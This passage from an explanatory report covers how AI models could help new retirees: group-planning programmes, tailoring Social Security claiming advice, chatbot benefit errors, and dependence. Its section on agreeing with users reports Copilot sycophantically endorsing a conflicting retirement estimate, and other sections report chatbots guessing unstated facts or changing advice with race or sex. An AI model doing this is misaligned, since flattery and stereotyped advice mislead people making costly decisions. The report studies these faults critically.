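2. They draw a map of the groups they belong to now and look for gaps.
3. They learn how those groups shape their sense of who they are.
4. They plan how to join new groups and how to keep up the existing ones that matter.
5. They work out what might go wrong and what they would do about it.

The researchers first tried it with 89 people aged 55 to 65. Immediately afterwards, participants were more satisfied with life and more inclined to plan for retirement, but no less anxious about retiring. There was no comparison group, so these gains could have come from the satisfaction of finishing something useful.

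They then ran a randomised comparison with 98 people, whose average age was 59 and most of whom worked full-time. Half did GROUPS 4 RETIREMENT. The other half spent the same time on a financial planning programme with a similar format, in which they listed their finances, estimated their retirement income and considered how to spend it. The table shows the average change from before the programmes to after them, on scales from 1 to 7.

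| Measure | GROUPS 4 RETIREMENT | Financial planning |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction they expected in retirement | +0.65 | +0.22 |
| Planning for social life | +2.15 | +1.17 |
| Planning for activities | +1.75 | +0.89 |
| Planning for finances | +0.95 | +0.83 |
| Thriving, a measure of general well-being | +0.26 | +0.18 |

The differences in the top three rows are too large to put down to chance, but those in the bottom two are not. The programmes did equally well on life satisfaction, sense of control, anxiety about retirement and planning for health.

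People who had just spent 45 minutes planning their social lives unsurprisingly felt readier to do more of it. The row on finances is more surprising, because people who had done the financial programme gained no more than the others. An hour of thinking about retirement may make people keener on planning of every kind, which could explain some of the gains in both groups.

The larger limitation is that the researchers measured everything immediately, so they know what people expected of retirement but not how it went. Nobody has checked whether participants joined a group or were happier once they had stopped work. La Rue and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they did not register their plans for the study in advance. Three of them developed GROUPS 4 HEALTH, the longer programme on which this one is based.

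GROUPS 4 HEALTH has better evidence behind it. It runs face to face over about six weeks, and in trials it reduced loneliness and depression among people in distress, with some benefits lasting a year. But participants met with a real group throughout, which may be much of the reason it worked. Someone learning about groups alone from a web page wouldn't have that contact.

An assistant could take someone through the same five parts in conversation and, unlike a single web session, return to the plan a month later. It would have to change the timing for someone like Tom, because the programme relies on people having time to make plans before they retire, and he had none.

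### Other programmes and digital coaches

Few researchers have tested programmes for people who have already retired. In *A Systematic Review of Psychosocial Interventions for Improving Well-Being in Retired Adults*, Yilmaz and Filiz (2026) went through about 6,000 records and found seven studies that met their criteria. The programmes in these studies reduced stress, anxiety and symptoms of depression, and improved happiness, resilience, life satisfaction and the quality of marriages. Yilmaz and Filiz conclude that such programmes are effective, but with only seven studies covering so many outcomes, each conclusion must rest on a few of them. It is safer to say that such programmes can help than that any particular one does. In *Factors affecting well-being among retired older adults*, Yasin, Al-Hamad and colleagues (2026), who are planning a larger review, describe the evidence on well-being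 in retirement as fragmented.

*The Impact of Digital Coaching Intervention for Improving Healthy Ageing Dimensions* (Santini, Fabbietti and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest thing to a trial of an assistant for new retirees, which took place in Italy and the Netherlands in 2021. People aged 55 or over who were within three years of retirement, before or after, received a phone app with a talking avatar. The app suggested exercise, social activities and ways to make retirement more meaningful, organised these into a plan and sent encouraging messages. Human coaches helped people use the app and stay motivated for the first five weeks, then people used it largely on their own for another five. Of the 91 who began, 62 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

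Physical activity rose in the first half and stayed up in the second. Mental well-being and confidence rose slightly while the human coaches were involved, then fell back. Social contact fell during the first five weeks. It then recovered according to the results section but kept falling according to the discussion, so the later trend is unclear. The share of people who rated their physical health as poor rose from 20% to 31% despite the exercise.

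These results don't show what effect the app had, because Santini and colleagues had no comparison group and pandemic restrictions were still changing. The results also don't show that human coaches raised well-being and the app alone couldn't. People may have been more cheerful in the first weeks simply because they were trying something new.

The participants' comments about the app are more instructive than the scores. They found it rigid. One Italian woman didn't feel like her usual Sunday walk after two days of heavy gardening, but the app marked users down for skipping an activity and gave them no way to explain why. Another couldn't remove an activity the app had put in her day. A Dutch participant wanted "an inspiration tool, not an administration tool". Many people retire partly to get away from being managed, and an assistant that sets daily targets and asks for reports will remind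 them of the job they just left.

Some of the app's suggestions did prompt people to act. A 69-year-old man said it had inspired him to ring his aunt and ask her to write out her recipes. The call gave him something to do, and gave his aunt a reason to feel needed and a chance to pass her recipes on. Several participants also asked for regular meetings with a human coach.

Current assistants can hold a conversation, so someone could tell them about the gardening and they could change the plan. Researchers have only begun to study how retirees might use them for this. Park and Lim interviewed 10 middle-aged people going through retirement transitions and saw three roles for generative AI, according to CIxD Lab's *Minseo presented a poster at CHI '25* (2025). It could help people work out who they are without the job, do what they want with their lives, and connect with others. The interviews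 covered what people hoped for as well as what they already did, so they provide ideas but don't test whether those ideas work.

### Mapping Tom's groups

Suppose Tom tells an assistant that he's no use to anyone these days. The assistant asks who used to count on him. Tom says the guys at work did, and so did a kids' baseball team he helped coach for a few summers. The assistant asks whether he'd like to go through the people and groups in his life and see which ones he'd want more of. Tom agrees, saying he has nothing else to do.

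It asks about one group at a time, and wants to know how much each matters to him and what gets in the way. After ten minutes, they have this:

| Group | How much it matters, out of 10 | Last contact | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseball team | 9 | Two summers ago | He can't throw or stand for long |
| His old crew at work | 8 | The day he was laid off | He's embarrassed that he was the one to go |
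| His brother's family | 6 | Thanksgiving | They live three hours away |
| Church | 2 | Years ago | Nothing, but he doesn't miss it |

The assistant asks Tom which one he'd like to start with. He says baseball, but that with his back he'd be no good to the team. The assistant asks if the team has any jobs he could do sitting down. Tom says somebody has to keep the scorebook, and the parents always make a mess of it. He would ask Luis, who runs the team, but he says they haven't spoken in two years and it would be strange to write now.

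The assistant offers to draft a short message and writes, "Hi Luis, it's Tom. My back won't let me throw any more, but I can still keep a scorebook. Could the team use one this spring?" Tom adds a joke about the parents and sends it himself. Before they finish, the assistant asks what he'd like to do if Luis already has a scorer. Tom says he might try a guy from work he used to eat lunch with.

An assistant working from a list of Tom's circumstances might well have recommended a church, because it is easy to join, costs nothing and has padded seats, but the map shows that he doesn't want that. An assistant that looked only for company might have sent him to watch from the stands, where he would have had people around him but no reason to turn up. As a scorer, he would have a job that the team notices when nobody does it, and he could teach it to the children. He also wouldn't have to call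 himself retired, and he could keep the role if he found work.

The draft is short and makes one request, so Luis can answer in a line. It doesn't mention loneliness or the layoff, because Tom didn't ask the assistant to include them. The assistant also left it to Tom to choose the group and send the draft.

Nobody has tested whether a conversation like this helps a man in Tom's position, and one message is small compared with the loss of a job. Luis may not reply. If Tom agrees, the assistant could ask in a week whether he has heard anything. If he hasn't, it could say that people often miss messages, ask whether he'd rather ring Luis or leave it, and bring up the man from work, but it shouldn't tell him to stay positive.

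## Generic advice and advice that fits the person

The standard advice to new retirees is to find a hobby and volunteer. It might help Anna, but it would do little for Tom and nothing for Ruth. Generic advice about money does more harm, because the best age to claim a pension depends on health, savings and family. In recent tests, chatbots often gave such facts little weight or guessed them instead of asking.

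### A test for generic advice

Generic advice stays the same when facts that should affect it change. An evaluator can test for it by asking an assistant the same question twice, with one such fact changed, and comparing the answers.

In an answer about Social Security that AARP got from ChatGPT, the chatbot suggested that delaying a claim might benefit people who expect a long life and also people with health issues. The advice suits the first group, but an illness that is likely to shorten life is usually a reason to claim sooner.

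General advice can be right for everyone. Social Security payments stop growing at 70, according to the Social Security Administration, so nobody gains by waiting longer to claim them. An assistant should give Anna, Tom and Ruth the same advice about this.

Advice can also look personal and still be generic. Suppose Anna has mentioned her garden, and an assistant replies that a former nurse who gardens would surely enjoy a new hobby and some volunteering. The reply mentions her career and her garden, but neither affects what it suggests.

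"Find a hobby and volunteer" fails the test for all three retirees, because the advice would stay the same if "retired by choice" were changed to "laid off", or "restless" to "content". Volunteering could suit Anna if it used her training, but a Saturday in a charity shop wouldn't. Tom needs an income and health insurance before he needs unpaid work, and Ruth has no problem for the advice to solve.

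Chatbots give different answers to the same question on different days, so the test requires asking each version several times before attributing a different answer to the changed fact. The answer can also change in the wrong direction.

### When to claim Social Security

Social Security is a good subject for the test because the rules are public and anyone can check the calculations. People born in 1960 or later get their full pension if they claim at 67. A table from the Social Security Administration shows that they get 70% of it if they claim at 62 and 124% if they wait until 70. Apart from cost-of-living increases, the amount generally stays the same for life.

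Suppose Tom would receive $2,000 a month at 67. The totals below are in today's money and ignore tax and investment returns.

| Tom claims at | Monthly payment | Total by age 75 | Total by age 84 | Total by age 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | $1,400 | $218,400 | $369,600 | $470,400 |
| 67 | $2,000 | $192,000 | $408,000 | $552,000 |
| 70 | $2,480 | $148,800 | $416,640 | $595,200 |

If he waits from 62 to 70, he gives up 96 payments of $1,400, or $134,400. From then on he gets an extra $1,080 a month, which makes up the loss in a little over 124 months, when he is about 80 years and five months old. If he could have invested the early payments at 2% a year above inflation, that age would rise to nearly 83.

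ChatGPT recommended waiting to claim Social Security when Beck (2026) asked it for *I Asked ChatGPT the Best Way To Claim Social Security*. Waiting looks sensible for the average person, since a man who turned 65 in April 2026 can expect to live to 84.2 on average, and a woman to 86.8, according to the Social Security Administration's *What Is The Best Age To Start Your Benefits?* A financial planner who reviewed ChatGPT's answer objected to its one-size-fits-all approach. Planners have an interest in saying so, but the objection is sound, because the best choice depends largely on how a person differs from the average. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2022) explains that the adjustments for claiming age are meant to give people who live to an average age roughly the same lifetime total whenever they claim.

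"Poor health" is too vague a basis for Tom's decision about when to claim Social Security. If he had a serious heart condition and died at 75, claiming at 62 would have brought him $69,600 more than waiting until 70. A bad back is painful but may not shorten his life at all.

**Savings.** To wait until 70, Tom would need $1,400 a month from somewhere else for eight years. He has little saved, so he can do that only if he gets a job. He could also claim at some point between 62 and 70. The Social Security Administration's month-by-month chart puts the pension at 72.5% after six months, or $1,450 for Tom, so he could look for work until then and claim if he hadn't found any.

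If Tom had a wife with a small pension of her own, his choice would also affect her income as a widow. According to AARP, a survivor's benefit can be as high as what the dead spouse was receiving or 82.5% of the full pension, whichever is more. Tom's widow could get up to $1,650 a month if he had claimed at 62 and $2,480 if he had waited until 70. If he waited and died at 75, the couple would have received $69,600 less by then than if he had claimed at 62, but her extra $830 a month would make that up in seven years.

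The same rule affects Anna differently. When one spouse dies, the other keeps the larger of the two benefits. If her husband's is larger, hers lasts only while both are alive, so she has less to gain by waiting to claim and he has more.

In *Beware of AI's Social Security "Advice"*, the economist Larry Kotlikoff objects to break-even calculations altogether. He argues that a larger pension is insurance against running out of money at 95, and that people should judge it as they judge fire insurance, which most of them never use. This is a strong argument for somebody who can afford to wait, but Tom can't wait for a larger pension if he has no other way to support himself in the meantime.

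### What the assistant should ask first

An assistant shouldn't recommend an age until it knows the facts that could change the answer. For Social Security, it should ask:

- **Have you already claimed?** Ruth, at 68, probably has. If she hasn't, her pension is still growing, and she should know that it stops at 70.
- **Could you pay your bills for the next few years without it?** If the answer is no, waiting until 70 is out of reach.
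- **Do you have an illness that is likely to shorten your life?**
- **Are you married, divorced or widowed, and does anyone depend on you?** "Lives alone" doesn't settle this. If Tom is a widower, he may be able to take a survivor's benefit now and leave his own pension to grow.
- **Do you expect to earn a wage?** In 2026, people who claim early lose $1 of pension for every $2 they earn above $24,480, according to Charles Schwab. If Tom claimed at 62 and then found a job at $40,000, he would lose $7,760 over a full year, more than five monthly payments, though the government would later raise his pension to make up for it.
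- **How will you get health insurance until you are 65?** This could well be Tom's largest bill, and it affects how long he can wait.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Planning your Social Security claiming age* includes much the same questions, about marriage, work, spending, savings and how long people expect to live. Yet almost every answer leads to a suggestion to wait. Even someone who doesn't expect a long life reads that claiming at the full retirement age "could still make sense". Waiting may well be right for most people, but the questions serve little purpose if nearly everyone gets the same advice.

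The bureau's page also suggests that widowed people can get the largest survivor's benefit by waiting until 70. The Congressional Research Service explains that this benefit stops growing at full retirement age. A widow with no other pension who was entitled to $1,650 a month and waited from 67 to 70 would give up $59,400 and gain nothing. An assistant that looked up the official advice could repeat this mistake, so it should check such claims against the rules.

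### How chatbots handle money and benefits

Early chatbots made crude mistakes. In an essay published by the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2024), ChatGPT planned a woman's retirement without counting Social Security or any investment returns. Newer models usually know the main rules, and their mistakes are harder for users to spot.

An assistant can take in a person's whole story and then use only one part of it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) in effect tested for generic advice on a large scale. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debts and family, and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products. They then built a simple statistical model to predict those choices from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

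For shares, the client's stated appetite for risk accounted for 88% of the weight with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% with GPT-5.4 and 54% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Ross and Lo also calculated a concentration score by squaring each detail's fraction of the weight and adding the results. With ten details, the score would be 0.1 if all counted equally and 1 if only one counted. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, of which appetite for risk contributed 0.77 (0.88 squared).

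No single portfolio is correct, and other researchers have found it broadly appropriate for chatbots to follow people's stated appetite for risk. But Ross and Lo point out that American standards for financial advice also cover a client's capacity to bear losses. Tom might call himself a bold investor, but he could still lose his rent money if the market fell. Web search was only a partial remedy. It spread each client's money more widely, but with the three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

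Chatbots also fill gaps without saying so. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), who work for the financial technology firm TIFIN, tested this in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* with questions about Indian investment funds. They gave three older models a single figure with an unclear label, which often wasn't the figure the user had asked for. Only one of the 162 answers included a question to the user. On the questions where the figure was the wrong one, 96 of 126 answers were wrong, compared with 7 of 126 when the models had every candidate figure, properly labelled. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers out of 126 and mostly pointed out the gap or asked the user.

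In another experiment by Yadav and colleagues, the right answer depended on whether an investor lived in India, because the fund must withhold tax from people who live abroad. The weaker models assumed the investor was a resident or applied an old tax rule, while the newest ones looked up the missing fact without being told to. The researchers picked some of the models because those models had failed in trial runs, so the results show how such mistakes happen but not how often. A similar mistake in the United States would be to assume that a man who lives alone has never married.

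Chatbots can miss rules in complicated Social Security cases. Kotlikoff invented a case in which Jane claimed benefits at 62 and was then offered a job paying $150,000 a year for four years. He asked chatbots how much the job would add to her lifetime benefits.

| Source | Gain from taking the job |
|---|---|
| Kotlikoff's own software | $168,425 |
| ChatGPT | $20,000 to $35,000 |
| Claude | about $184,000 |
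| Perplexity | about $114,000 |

ChatGPT missed the limit on earnings and the later adjustment for it. All three missed that Jane could suspend her pension at 67 and restart it at 70, when it would be 24% larger. Kotlikoff sells the software that supplied the answers treated as correct, and a handful of cases can't establish an error rate, but the omitted rules do exist.

In another of these cases, a decisive fact did change the assistants' advice. James is 62 and has a wife of 54 and an adult son who has been disabled since birth. Waiting until 70 would be a mistake for him, because his wife and son can't collect benefits on his record until he claims. Claude and Perplexity both said he should claim immediately. They were much less reliable on the amount at stake, which Claude put at about $90,000 and Perplexity at $264,000, compared with roughly $124,000 from Kotlikoff's software.

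The closest figure for how often AI models get benefit rules wrong is for SNAP, the American food benefit, whose rules also change often. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), updated in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of questions correctly. Vals AI has since retired the test because performance had saturated, so current models probably do better.

Asking a second chatbot doesn't reliably catch a mistake. Quartz (2026) reported that Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini put the same three questions to seven chatbots. For one family's emergency fund, the answers ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. White's *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think* reports that five chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings each year and two recommended 5%. For someone with $300,000, that means either $12,000 or $15,000 a year. Agreement between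 chatbots is also weak evidence that an answer is right, since 4% is a well-known rule of thumb that some financial advisers now consider too high.

### Helping people say what matters

James's case worked out because the question mentioned his son. Many people wouldn't think to mention a fact like that. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which people with little financial knowledge told a chatbot less about their situation and got less personal advice. In a simulation, following that advice left them nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60 than they might have been. It also left people who were new to asking chatbots about money nearly $100,000 behind those with more experience. MIT Sloan (2026) concludes from the study that people may need guidance on asking better questions. It would be more practical for the assistant to ask the questions, because someone who doesn't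 know a rule exists can't know which facts it depends on.

Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, collected 57 requests for help with phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 and over. The most common fault was leaving out something essential. Other requests were long-winded, too vague or full of irrelevant detail that hid the problem. When a language model clarified and reworded the requests before trying to solve them, the share of correct solutions rose from 35% to 69%. Younger helpers also understood the reworded requests better.

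Those questions were about apps, but the method should also work for pensions. If Tom writes three paragraphs about the layoff, his back and a letter from the government, the assistant could reply, "You want to know whether to start Social Security now or wait for a job. Is that right?" It should also keep his original words, because a passing remark that might seem irrelevant, such as one about his late wife, could decide the answer.

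### Guessing from age and background

An assistant could save time by guessing from someone's age, sex and circumstances. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works, using a survey of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. They gave a language model seven facts about each person, including age, income, education and marital status, and asked it to predict the person's answers to questions about retirement. They then repeated this with about 175 of the person's other survey answers.

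The model also had to predict how likely people thought they were to be working full-time after 63. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.08 with their answers when it used the seven facts, and 0.28 when it used the longer profile. This means it accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people in the first case and about 8% in the second. It did better at predicting how long people expected to live, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50, probably because age itself is quite informative about that.

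With only the seven facts, the model's predictions clustered in the middle and missed people with strong views. It also predicted that nearly everyone would answer a question about compound interest correctly, when many of them got it wrong. An assistant that made the same error could skip an explanation someone needed. Garzón and colleagues used a fairly small model because privacy rules kept the survey data off the large commercial ones, and a stronger model might predict better. Still, an assistant can ask Tom in one line whether he wants another job, which works better than predicting his answer from either profile.

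Stereotyping is the opposite fault to generic advice, because the advice changes with facts that should be irrelevant. One can check for it by changing only such a fact. White reports that when Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini changed only the race or sex of the head of the household, some of the advice changed considerably. Wording can have a similar effect. In the study that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery" and got more cautious advice, while men more often used "portfolio" and "crypto" and got bolder advice. The bolder advice led to higher simulated wealth, but that doesn't make it better for a 62-year-old who can't afford a loss.

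The assistant should use Ruth's age where a rule depends on it and ask her about the rest. Being 68 changes what she can do about Social Security, but it is little evidence of whether she wants her savings in cash or can follow a percentage. Assuming that she wants cash or can't follow percentages would probably sound condescending as well.

### Long questioning and private data

Six questions are a lot for someone who typed one line. The assistant can begin with the figures for 62, 67 and 70, which are useful in themselves, and then ask the question most likely to change the answer. For Tom, that question is how he would pay his bills in the meantime. The assistant should stop asking once no reply could make a difference. If Tom has no other income, no prospect of work and no other benefit to claim, it doesn't need to ask how long his parents lived.

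Fitting advice to a person also means collecting private facts. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT also stores what people tell it about their money as "financial memories", which they can view or delete. Users can disconnect their accounts and decide whether OpenAI may train models on their conversations, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT*.

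A linked bank account could help with a budget, because people often misremember what they spend. It would add little to Tom's decision about Social Security, because a bank statement doesn't show whether he is a widower, how ill he is or whether he still wants to work. Rough figures such as "about $2,000 a month at 67" are enough for that decision, and he should never need to type in his Social Security number.

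### Agreeing with what the user already wants

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Advice can seem to fit someone perfectly because it repeats their opinion. Ross and Lo's results suggest this danger, since clients were most likely to get risky advice when they asked for risk, although the study didn't test what happens when a client argues.

In one anecdote, from GOBankingRates' *ChatGPT Told Me When I’ll Be Able To Retire*, Microsoft's Copilot estimated that the writer could retire between 75 and 77, and then at 71 once Social Security was included. When shown ChatGPT's estimate of 92, or 81 with Social Security, Copilot called that estimate "mathematically sound", although the writer's finances hadn't changed.

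A person's wishes should affect an assistant's advice but not its arithmetic. If Tom says he would rather have $1,400 now than $2,480 later because he wants to visit his brother while his back still allows it, the advice should take account of that. If he says everyone loses by waiting, he is wrong, and the assistant should show him the totals for ages 84 and 90. One way to check an assistant is to ask the same question twice, once leaning towards claiming now and once towards waiting, and see whether it gives the same break-even age.

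### When to send someone to an office or an adviser

"Consult a professional" can be generic advice too. When Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini asked how a couple should invest, Gemini made no recommendation and suggested consulting a professional. If an assistant says this to everyone, it doesn't help people decide whether they need one. It should give a specific reason for the referral and tell people what to ask the professional.

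The Social Security Administration is the right place to ask when the answer depends on records the assistant can't see, or when someone is about to file a claim. Its online account estimates a pension from the person's actual earnings, as the National Council on Aging explains, so Tom should check his $2,000 figure there before relying on the sums above. He should also ask the agency whether he qualifies for a survivor's or disability benefit. Anna, who is 65, should find out now whether her husband's insurance lets her delay joining Medicare, because signing up late can mean a penalty for as long as she has Medicare coverage.

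They may not reach a person by phone. AARP called the agency's 800 number about 25 times to test the AI that now answers it. On some calls it couldn't answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, and on others it confused retirement benefits with a separate payment for people on low incomes. AARP doesn't present this as a scientific test, but a widower in Tom's position would ask those basic questions. The assistant should suggest that he ask to speak to a member of staff and write down what they tell him.

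A licensed adviser is worth paying for when a decision is large, hard to reverse and has complicated tax consequences, such as how to draw on several retirement accounts, or when a family is like James's. Andrew Lo, who co-wrote *One Size Fits None*, told CBS News that AI struggles with tax and, unlike a human adviser, has no legal duty to act in the client's interest (MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, *How Accurate is AI Retirement Planning?*). Human advisers can have conflicts of interest too. Kotlikoff argues that firms paid a share of the savings they manage have a reason to recommend claiming Social Security early, so that clients leave those savings invested. The assistant should therefore suggest asking any adviser how they are paid and whether they must put the client's interests first.

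## When reliance becomes dependence

An assistant that does a job for someone can leave them less able to do it themselves. In several recent experiments, people who had gotten answers from an AI did worse than others once they lost access to it. Other experiments found no such harm, and few participants are known to have been of retirement age. Older people who use digital technology tend to keep their mental abilities for longer, though that may be because people with sharp minds use more technology. How much losing an ability matters to a retiree depends largely on which tasks they hand over and whether they want to stay able to do them.

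### Reliance, misplaced trust and dependence

Reliance means using a tool for a task, and it is often sensible. If Anna adds up her bills with a calculator, she saves time and loses nothing she cares about. Reliance becomes dependence when it leaves a person less able or less willing to manage without the tool. Misplaced trust is a separate problem, in which someone accepts a wrong answer.

Suppose an assistant tells Anna that she can put off joining Medicare when she can't, and she believes it. She has trusted a wrong answer, but she isn't dependent, because she could still ring her husband's insurer to check. Now suppose the assistant is always right. After three years of pasting every letter from the insurer into it, Anna has become dependent, because she no longer reads the letters and wouldn't know what to do with one. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues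 (2026) point out that much of the research on reliance is about wrong advice, but that even correct help can make people think less for themselves.

A more accurate assistant reduces misplaced trust, but it could increase dependence, since its users have less reason to keep doing the tasks themselves. Dependence then makes the rare mistake more harmful, because someone who no longer understands a form can't tell that a figure on it is wrong.

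Dependence in this sense means losing an ability, not just needing help. Tom can't carry heavy shopping because of his back, so an assistant that orders deliveries for him hasn't taken away anything he could do before. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence, which concerns missing the chatbot rather than losing an ability.

People may not notice dependence while it develops. *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* describes a study that surveyed 589 students and early-career workers three times. Those who left the core of their thinking to AI reported less motivation and poorer thinking than those who used it to support their own, but both groups had the same immediate benefits. A retiree's satisfaction with an assistant is therefore a poor guide to whether they are becoming dependent on it.

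### If the assistant vanished tomorrow

A simple test is to ask what the person could do, and whom they could call, if they lost access to the assistant tomorrow. This could happen, since companies raise prices and close services, and people forget their passwords. The answer is most useful when compared with what the person could do before they had the assistant.

If the assistant that prepares Anna's tax return vanished in March, she would need last year's return, this year's papers and the number of a tax preparer. She wouldn't need to know how to fill in every line, any more than people who hire accountants do. But if her records existed only inside the assistant, and she no longer knew what income she and her husband had, a preparer would struggle to help her. The assistant can prevent this by giving her a copy of the return and a page explaining where each figure came from.

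Remembering appointments is an easier case, because people have relied on paper calendars for generations. Ruth loses no skill worth keeping if an assistant reminds her about the eye clinic. But she could lose track of the appointment if the assistant holds the only record of it. A printed list on the fridge solves that problem, and if she loses the list too, she can ring the clinic.

Relying on an assistant becomes worrying when a retiree uses it to decide how to spend the week. Suppose Tom asks an assistant every morning what he should do that day, and it gives him decent suggestions. If it vanished after six months, he would still know the way to the library, but he might have lost the habit of asking himself what he wanted to do. If the suggestions had all been for things he could do alone, he would also have nobody to call. The assistant could ask Tom for his own idea first, and favour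 plans with people who would ring him if he didn't turn up.

People can misjudge what they could do alone. According to Maier and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted use of ChatGPT did not recognise that their later exam performance had suffered. Trying is more reliable than guessing, so if Tom likes the idea, he could plan one week in four without the assistant and see how it goes.

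### How carers encourage dependence

The psychologist Margret Baltes studied why older people in care do less for themselves than they can. For *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, she and her colleagues observed 40 nursing-home residents over three 14-day periods, three months apart. They recorded what a resident did, such as getting dressed alone or waiting for help, and what the people around the resident did next.

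They then looked for responses that followed a particular behaviour more often than expected by chance. If staff help a resident in 10% of all observed moments, but in 60% of those just after the resident asks for help with a button, then asking evidently brings help. If staff speak to the resident in 5% of all moments, and also in 5% of those after the resident does up the button alone, then managing alone has not made staff any more likely to speak.

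The real results were as lopsided as this invented example. People consistently supported residents who behaved dependently while washing, dressing or eating, but didn't respond in any particular way to residents who looked after themselves. They supported other constructive activity only some of the time. Baltes called this pattern the dependency-support script, a routine that both sides follow without having decided to.

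The staff needn't have been lazy or unkind. Helping was their job, and dressing someone is quicker than waiting while they struggle with buttons. For a resident, waiting for help may have been the surest way to get ten minutes of company.

In *The dependency-support script in institutions*, Baltes and Wahl (1992) extended the research to people living in the community. They found the same pattern in private homes as in institutions, among relatives as well as staff, and among both healthier and less healthy people. When the researchers trained carers to respond to independence, older people did significantly more for themselves, so at least some of their earlier helplessness had come from the way others treated them.

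An assistant can easily fall into the same script because it usually replies only when someone asks for something. It sees the forms Tom struggles with but not the ones he fills in himself. Suppose he asks it to check a benefits form he has completed. If the assistant returns its own polished version, he learns that his effort was pointless. It should instead point out the one box he got wrong and let him correct it. It also shouldn't praise him for filling in a form, since he has been doing that for forty years.

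The nursing-home residents were probably much frailer than most new retirees, who can find company in ways other than asking for help. The script is more likely to matter to Tom than to Anna because he lives alone and has fewer people to talk to.

### Outside support and older minds

Psychologists have long known that older people remember much better when something prompts them. The gap between young and old is large when people have to recall a list of words with no help, and much smaller when they only have to recognise the words. But Lindenberger and Mayr (2013), in *Cognitive aging*, argue that older people come to rely on prompts even when they don't need them and would do better without them.

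Their most striking example is an experiment in which people judged either the colour or the shape of an object, following a label that told them which. After 43 rounds, one of the two tasks ended for good. The researchers had explained this carefully beforehand, so nobody needed the label any more. Young adults looked at it in only 15% to 20% of the remaining rounds, but older adults still looked at it in more than 80%, which slowed them down.

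When the researchers removed the labels for those later rounds, the older adults stayed highly accurate and lost much less time. They had already been able to manage without the prompt. Other experiments had a similar result with word pairs that people could remember or look up in a table. Older adults preferred the table even after they had learned the pairs, but switched to memory when the table was no longer available.

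Lindenberger and Mayr think some older people use prompts because their ability to keep a goal in mind has weakened. They think others have got used to prompts as a sensible response to that general decline, and use them even for tasks they could do unaided. They suggest that chronic reliance on technology could let abilities waste through disuse and reduce motivation, but that technology could help maintain abilities if it combined support with challenge.

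This argument rests mainly on laboratory tasks, in which the time lost was often a fraction of a second, and it doesn't show that a bin-day reminder harms anyone's brain. But it does suggest that an assistant should occasionally check whether a reminder is still useful. If Ruth agrees, the assistant could drop her bin-day reminder for a few weeks to see whether she remembers, but it should not try this with her heart tablets.

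The wording of a reminder matters too. Lindenberger and Mayr describe a memory study in which students wrote three cues for each of 504 words. A week later, they recalled an average of 327 words with their own cues, far more than with another person's. Older adults showed a similar but weaker benefit. An assistant could therefore ask Ruth how she wants a reminder worded. "Pat's cat, key under the pot" may work better for her than "Pet care, 10 a.m."

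### When the visits stop

An experiment from the 1970s suggests that taking away company can harm people even if they benefited from it. Richard Schulz, an American psychologist, randomly divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four equal groups. Students visited the residents in three of the groups for about two months.

- Some residents decided when the students came and how long they stayed.
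- Others had no say but knew in advance when to expect a visit.
- Others received visits at unpredictable times.
- The rest received no visits.

Schulz reported in 1976 that retirement home residents who could choose or predict when visitors came ended up healthier, more active and in better spirits than the others, while those who received unpredictable visits benefited little.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa then followed the residents for up to three and a half years after the visits ended. In 1978 they reported that the people who had gained from the visits had since declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the others had stayed fairly stable. Each group started with ten people, so one or two serious illnesses could have changed the averages a good deal. The participants were also much older than most new retirees. Still, this is a rare case in which researchers went back to see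 what happened after they withdrew company from older people.

Another nursing-home experiment had a better outcome. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, staff encouraged some residents to make their own decisions and gave each of them a plant to look after. They told a comparison group that the staff were responsible for them, and watered that group's plants. Residents with more responsibility became more alert and active and felt better, and the benefits were still visible 18 months later. One explanation is that these residents had learned to do something for themselves, whereas the benefit in the other experiment depended on the students, who left. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to prove this.

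People can form attachments to AI companions, so a company or agency that offers one should plan how to end the service before launching it. This is especially true of public programmes such as New York's, which gives robots to people because they are isolated. An agency whose funding runs out could give users several months' notice, let them choose how quickly to cut down, and arrange for a person to ring them during and after the change. Tom would also lose less if his companion had helped him get back in touch with two friends than if it had only chatted to him.

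The students' visits were good for many of the residents while they lasted, so the risk of losing a companion doesn't mean lonely people should never be given one. No one has repeated Schulz's study with AI companions. People may miss a chatbot less than they miss a student, or may be able to replace it the same day.

### Experiments on AI and unaided performance

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that AI help can leave people worse off once it is taken away. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans for three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip a problem, and their pay didn't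 depend on their answers, so skipping was a fair measure of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI help | Solved unaided, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
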